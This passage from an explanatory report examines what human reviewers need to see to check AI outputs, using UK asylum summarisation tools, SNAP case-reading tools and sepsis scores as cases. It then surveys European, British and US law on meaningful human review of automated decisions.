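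These are good reasons to report the number of patients and the interval beside each rate, and to explain what the rate measures, but much weaker reasons to withhold the figures. A hospital can't warn its reviewers about a weakness it doesn't know of, and it would struggle to find the weakness itself. A hospital that treats ten dialysis patients with sepsis a year would need a decade to collect 100 cases. A developer with 200 such customers could collect 2,000 in one year, provided the hospitals agreed to share their results.

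Developers can disclose some limitations without subgroup figures. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so it underestimated how ill they were. A developer could have told hospitals in one line that the score predicted costs. A doctor whose very ill patient had a low score would then have had a reason to disregard the score.

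If the developer has tested the sepsis tool on only ten dialysis patients, it can tell the hospital so. The hospital can then note beside these patients' scores that the tool is largely untested on them. The nurse still wouldn't know how often a low score is wrong, but she would know not to skip a blood test because of one.

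## What must a reviewer see when the output is a generated summary?

A developer can count the septic patients a score misses, because each patient either had sepsis or did not, but omissions from a summary are much harder to count. When a language model condenses a long interview, there may be no score, threshold or fixed list of features whose contributions software could display. The summary may contain a false statement or leave out an important fact. A reviewer can check a statement she doubts, but nothing in the text shows where a fact was left out.

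Britain's Home Office uses two tools of this kind to help decide asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) uses the department's notes on conditions in other countries to answer caseworkers' questions. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. According to a legal opinion that the network also reported on, the tools create new text for the caseworker instead of indexing what is already in the file.

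### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of ACS in two offices in 2024. Caseworkers logged their own times for 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Reviewing a transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, took 23 minutes less on average with a summary. This 32 per cent saving implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72.

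Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9 per cent to be inaccurate or to lack information, and withdrew them. This protected the applicants, but it also removed the outputs that would have shown whether caseworkers notice mistakes. The Home Office later sampled decisions from both groups and found similar quality, and no caseworker it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced a decision. Neither finding shows how caseworkers would have responded to the withdrawn summaries.

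The summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simpler. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the answer behind it, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Only 26 caseworkers replied to a survey, and about six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries.

APS did give references, and caseworkers had to open the full policy note before relying on an answer. They reported that the tool provided enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. It saved them an average of 37 minutes per case, more than ACS did, so a tool can give references and still save time.

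### From the pilot to every caseworker

ACS went into general use on 27 April 2026. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris stressed that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's text against the original. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript, read the summary days later without comparing the two, and then write her decision from the summary.

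Specialists no longer check every summary. Between April and July they checked 203. The published counts show that 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that summaries go to a second review if they fail the first or someone flags them. That review covered 56 summaries, and 30 failed, so the confirmed failure rate would be 30 in 203, or 15 per cent. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between about 10 and 20 per cent.

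Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group, points out that both rates are well above the pilot's 9 per cent. The tool may have got worse, but the specialists may also have applied a different standard. According to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting an overview of the case or scores 2 or below for consistency with the facts. The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the most important facts are missing, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. The 15 per cent may therefore leave out some summaries that the pilot's specialists would have rejected.

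Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3 per cent of summaries. That figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The 203 summaries checked are enough to estimate a rough error rate. The more serious problem is that nearly all the others reached caseworkers without the check that every summary had in the pilot. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even 10 per cent of several thousand summaries were bad, caseworkers either missed most of the mistakes or did not report them.

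They also have little time to look. In a survey for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), 84 per cent of 252 caseworkers said senior managers prioritised quantity of work over quality. The inspectors, whose work preceded the rollout of ACS, also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT without permission in decision letters and interviews. A specialist reviewing such a letter has no particular reason to check a paragraph against its source unless she knows a chatbot wrote it.

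The inspector has since asked Open Rights Group for more information about the approved tools while deciding what to inspect next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, which would be much more informative if they recorded what caseworkers did with the failed summaries.

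### A missing date

An invented applicant belonged to an opposition party that his government banned on 1 March 2024. The British policy note treats members as at risk only if they remained active after the ban. His interview has 180 numbered answers. In answer 31, he says that he joined in 2019 and handed out leaflets. In answer 112, while talking about his brother, he mentions that they were both still handing out leaflets on 20 May 2024.

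The tool writes a summary and, unlike the real tool, links each sentence to an answer. The caseworker opens all the links. The table shows three of them.

| Sentence in the summary | Linked answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| He joined the party in 2019 and handed out leaflets. | Answer 31 gives the same account | True |
| Police searched his home twice. | Answer 64 describes one search | False, and she corrects it |
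| He left the country in July 2024. | Answer 140 gives the same month | True |

Every sentence is now true, and she refuses the claim because she sees no sign that he was active after the ban. No sentence mentions 20 May, so no link leads to answer 112. The links may make matters worse, because a caseworker who has checked every sentence has good reason to think she has been thorough.

To catch the omission, the reviewer has to start from the transcript or the policy note instead of the summary. Software could list every date in the transcript that is missing from the summary. If the transcript contains 14 dates and the summary includes nine, she has five answers to read, which takes two and a half minutes at half a minute each. This search would find "20 May" but would miss dates described indirectly, such as "the week after my brother's wedding".

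A checklist based on the policy note would also cover that case. It would include the question of whether the applicant was active after 1 March 2024, and the caseworker would look for the answer in the transcript. If a language model fills in the checklist, it can cite answer 112 for a "yes" but has nothing to cite for a "no", so a person has to search the transcript whenever the model reports no evidence. The checklist also works only if someone knew in advance which facts decide such claims.

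The applicant could probably find the mistake fastest, since he knows when he last handed out leaflets. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but Alsherif and Deen report that applicants can't see the summary and that nobody tells them about the AI. An office could show each applicant his summary and ask what is missing, though some would need an interpreter and many would want a lawyer.

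These comparisons with the transcript don't help if the interviewer never asked about the dates. Only the applicant or a further interview could then supply them. Borders inspectors found cases in which caseworkers had told applicants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts.

Links still help reviewers catch invented material. The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman partly on the basis of a country policy note that nobody could find, and a tribunal judge relied on the same note in rejecting her appeal. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* recounts the case from a report in the Guardian. Whatever produced the reference, a link to the note would have let a reviewer check within seconds whether it existed.

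Immigration judges may now use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence and to check whether their draft decisions deal with the matters raised in evidence and submissions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. If both the summary and the draft left out 20 May, a judge who compared only the two would think the draft was complete, so the judge has to check the draft against the transcript itself.

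### Confidence and reasons in the model's own words

A single figure for a model's confidence in a whole summary is hard to interpret. If each of 20 statements has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 67 per cent. A caseworker needs to know which statement is doubtful, and even perfectly calibrated figures for every statement would not cover facts that the model left out.

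People also tend to trust fluent text too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments used questions with known answers, so the benefit might be smaller for a summary, where a caseworker must also judge what is relevant.

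Software could instead shade the words to which the language model gave the lowest probabilities. A model writes a small piece of text at a time and calculates probabilities for what could come next. A low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to put something, such as "searched" and "raided". The false word "twice" might have had a high probability and been left unshaded. Shading also can't reveal that the summary omits the leaflets of 20 May, because there is no text about them to shade.

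When a model drafts a finding, it can also give a reason, for example that an applicant is not credible because his dates conflict. The model generates this reason like the rest of the text, so the reason may not describe what led to the finding. The draft might have been more favourable if the transcript had named a different nationality, even though the reason mentions only dates. An office could test this by changing the nationality in a copy of the transcript and running both versions through the model many times, because the same transcript can produce different drafts.

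A caseworker with one file can't run that test, but she can check whether the dates conflict and whether the conflict matters. The students who corrected more of ChatGPT-5's answers after reading its reasoning could likewise compare the reasoning with the question. A stated reason can help a reviewer in this way even if it is not what produced the answer. However, it doesn't prove that nothing else influenced the draft.

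### AI case reading in food assistance

American food-assistance agencies use AI to look for mistakes in case files before they pay. States with high payment error rates will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. Michigan Public reports that the threshold is 6 per cent and that Michigan's rate was nearly 10 per cent last year. The state's health department introduced a tool that helps employees review cases line by line, according to Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In March, the department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, reported the potential errors found after 17,500 case reads. They average about $100 for each read in which the tool found any.

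Accounts of his testimony do not describe what employees see behind a suspected error. If the screen shows only a phrase such as "income may be incorrect", an employee has to repeat much of the review. She could check the error quickly if the screen also showed the wage the tool used, the payslip it came from and the rule it applied. Pennsylvania's case tracker at least identifies the kind of problem, such as a missing signature or a wage calculation, when it alerts caseworkers, according to the Times Observer's *State unveils system to reduce SNAP error rates* (2025), which does not describe the tracker as AI. An employee can confirm a missing signature by opening one page.

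Evidence from other states is limited. Marketplace, drawing on Rebecca Plevin's reporting for Proof News, describes states spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for possible errors. It does not compare what staff see in each system. Without tests, the states can't know how many errors the systems miss.

The missed mistakes could mainly hurt applicants. Knezek told senators that the tool would let his department scan every case and focus on those most likely to raise the payment error rate. But Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) cites the Brookings Institution's point that the rate does not count wrongful rejections. A tool meant to lower that rate could leave out a mother's childcare costs, which might have entitled her to help, without worsening the rate. To find such omissions, the department would have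 to compare a sample of rejected applications, including those in which the tool found nothing wrong, with the documents applicants sent in.

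## What does the law require a reviewer to be able to see?

None of the main European, British and American rules gives a benefits officer reviewing a score a clear right to see the data behind it. Most of them entitle the person affected, or the organisation that uses the system, to information. But under European and British data protection law, what the reviewer can see helps determine whether a decision counts as a human one.

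### Article 22 and token reviewers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect her to a similar degree. A demand to repay a benefit would qualify. Article 22 makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public authority can usually rely only on the last exception.

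Article 22 does not apply if an official takes a real part in the decision. European guidelines say the official's involvement must be meaningful and "not just a token gesture". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft of guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that those guidelines require the official to consider all the data relevant to the decision. This can include facts the algorithm never used, such as an explanation from the person concerned.

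Article 22 therefore helps the reviewer only indirectly, because an office that wants to avoid the ban has to give her enough information to make her own decision. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators and courts use them.

People affected by a decision have their own rights, including a right to the explanation that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires for automated decisions. If an office gives its reviewer real influence over the decision, it may no longer owe the claimant an explanation of the software's logic under the GDPR. He can still ask for the personal data the office holds about him, which would include the wage of £2,800.

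In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider package. The existing text applies until the EU adopts a change.

### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, extended Article 22 to companies that only produce scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

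The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally would not have the information. The ruling closes the gap by making SCHUFA answerable to the applicant. It does not require SCHUFA to tell the bank's loan officer anything, so the officer may know no more about the score than before.

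A reviewer who sees only a score is in a weak legal position because she has nothing to weigh against it. She could accept every score, which would let the score determine the outcome, or reject some at random, which would not be a meaningful assessment. Either way, her office would find it hard to show that a person had made the decision. Giving her a file would help only if she had time to read it.

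The court did not say how often a reviewer may agree with a score before the score plays a "determining role". In the invented benefit office, where 800 of every 1,000 flags are right, a perfect reviewer would uphold 800. The reviewer who closes 120 wrong flags and 40 right ones upholds 840, and one who checks nothing upholds all 1,000. If the tool were right 95 per cent of the time, even a perfect reviewer would uphold 950. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence by itself that the score plays a determining role, and a court would also need to know what the reviewer looked at.

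Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the SCHUFA ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, expects the "determining role" to be harder to establish outside credit, where the evidence that people have given up their discretion may be less clear. Britain's Home Office, for example, used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and gave some applicants more scrutiny than others. The Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them.

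A benefit flag raises the same difficulty, since it refers a claim to an official instead of deciding it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that agencies may select cases by risk without a specific law if they have addressed the danger of discrimination and an official then makes a meaningful assessment. The authority later added that a light, expected check does not normally affect someone significantly, but that storing the names of people marked as risks, or sharing them with other agencies, can do so.

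### SyRI and the Dutch guidance

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that linked records from several public bodies to find possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. A match could lead to a risk report, which marked a person as worth investigating. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly so that people could not adapt their behaviour to them.

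The court found that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. It did not show which objective facts could justify concluding that someone was a higher risk, and people did not automatically learn that they were the subject of a report. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. The state did not appeal.

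The judgment was about what citizens and courts could verify, and it did not set out what an investigator must be able to see. It could still help investigators, because an agency that has to show which facts justify a flag must record them, and it can then show them to its staff as well.

In its later draft guidance, the Dutch authority asks organisations whether their reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can get more if they don't, and whether they can disregard, supplement or correct the algorithm's data. It gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. It also warns that asking people for more information can burden them. The authority describes the draft as a tool and not a checklist, so failing one question does not automatically make a decision unlawful. It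 published the final version in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax administration, applies these ideas to more than 100 tools that the administration was using to select cases. The administration reported human intervention for over three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15 per cent. The authority asked it to find out whether the intervention was meaningful.

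The letter says that an employee's assessment may not be meaningful enough if she can't obtain all the data relevant to the decision. She must also understand, at least in outline, how the tool makes its selections. Of all these texts, the letter comes closest to requiring a reviewer to know something about the model. But this knowledge can be general, so a training session on how the childcare model's scorecard worked might have met the standard even if officials never learned why the model had selected a particular parent.

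For some tools, even an outline would be hard to provide. Staff had based the selection criteria on general experience for 40 per cent of the tools, and for nearly 15 per cent nobody had recorded how staff chose the criteria. The authority asked for a plan, due by December 2025, to review all the tools.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of high-risk systems, including many that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Under Article 14, a provider must supply its system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

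- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so that they can detect anomalies, faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such outputs;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available.

These duties are meant to help the reviewer herself, whereas the instructions under Article 13 go to the deployer. These duties do not list what her screen must show. A provider might comply with a feature attribution, a confidence figure or a good manual, depending on the system. Both sets of duties will apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

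The Act also covers fewer tools than the GDPR. Software that only carries out rules written entirely by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The Dutch tax administration had used machine learning to set or weight the criteria for only a few of its tools. If other agencies are similar, many officials who review flags will have to rely on data protection law alone.

### Britain permits more automation

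The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

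The largest change concerns decisions where the reviewer's involvement fails the test. The GDPR bans these decisions unless an exception applies. British law now allows most of them, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

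The British safeguards give information to the affected person, and a reviewer may need it only if that person complains. An office could therefore decide automatically and have an official look at the payroll entries only after the man notices the mistake and brings in his payslip.

The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection sets a higher standard for the reviewer. It says she should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all available input data and take additional factors into account. "All available input data" is more specific than anything in Article 22, though it could still exclude data she has not been given. The guidance predates the 2025 Act, and the Commissioner's office marked it as under review when the law changed, so an organisation should check whether newer guidance has kept the phrase.

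### The American test for clinical software

American law has an unusually direct test of what a reviewer can see, but only for some health software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that gives recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

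The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that developers describe the inputs, the logic and the underlying data in plain language. It also recommended that the software alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026, but the test is in a statute, which only Congress can change.

Software that fails the test is subject to the FDA's device rules, but its developer has not broken the law. The doctor may still see only a score, although the regulator may have examined how the software performs. The test therefore gives developers a reason to show doctors the reasoning behind the software's output, but doctors have no right under the test to demand it.

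### Could the official decide without the payroll entries?

Suppose the official in the invented benefit office upholds the flag without seeing the wage the software used. The table gives the readings of the law most and least favourable to the office.

| Rule | She could decide | She could not |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | She examined other evidence, such as a bank statement, and was free to close the claim | She never considered the reported wage, which is relevant data, so the software in effect decided; the office needs a law that allows this |
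| SyRI judgment | It does not cover what an official sees | If nobody could verify the flag, the law behind the system might fail |
| Dutch guidance | It offers questions for organisations to consider, and other evidence may be enough | She could not obtain all the relevant data, so her review lacked meaning |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | She knew what a score of 0.82 means and where the tool is weak | She could not interpret 0.82, or notice an anomaly, without the £2,800 |
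| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, but if her involvement was not meaningful, the office owes the man the safeguards | The model used health data and the office did not meet the stricter conditions |
| US clinical test | It does not apply to benefits | In a comparable hospital tool, the developer would lose the exemption, though a doctor could still decide |

The stricter reading of Article 22 is more convincing if the reported wage is the office's only evidence against the man. An official who demands money because of an earnings gap, without knowing either figure, has not assessed whether the gap exists. The Dutch authority accepts that a rule comparing what people declare with what employers report can normally be justified as a way of selecting cases. That makes the flag easier to defend, but it does not prove that the man owes anything.

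Even the stricter readings might not help him. The office could show the official the £2,800 without the payroll entries behind it and still say that she had considered the input data, although that figure alone would not reveal the mistake. None of these texts specifies whether "relevant data" includes the source records for an input that looks complete.

The GDPR and British law both require an organisation to keep personal data accurate. The office may therefore have breached its duty by storing the doubled wage, regardless of what the official saw. But it can meet that duty by correcting its payroll feed, without changing what her screen shows.
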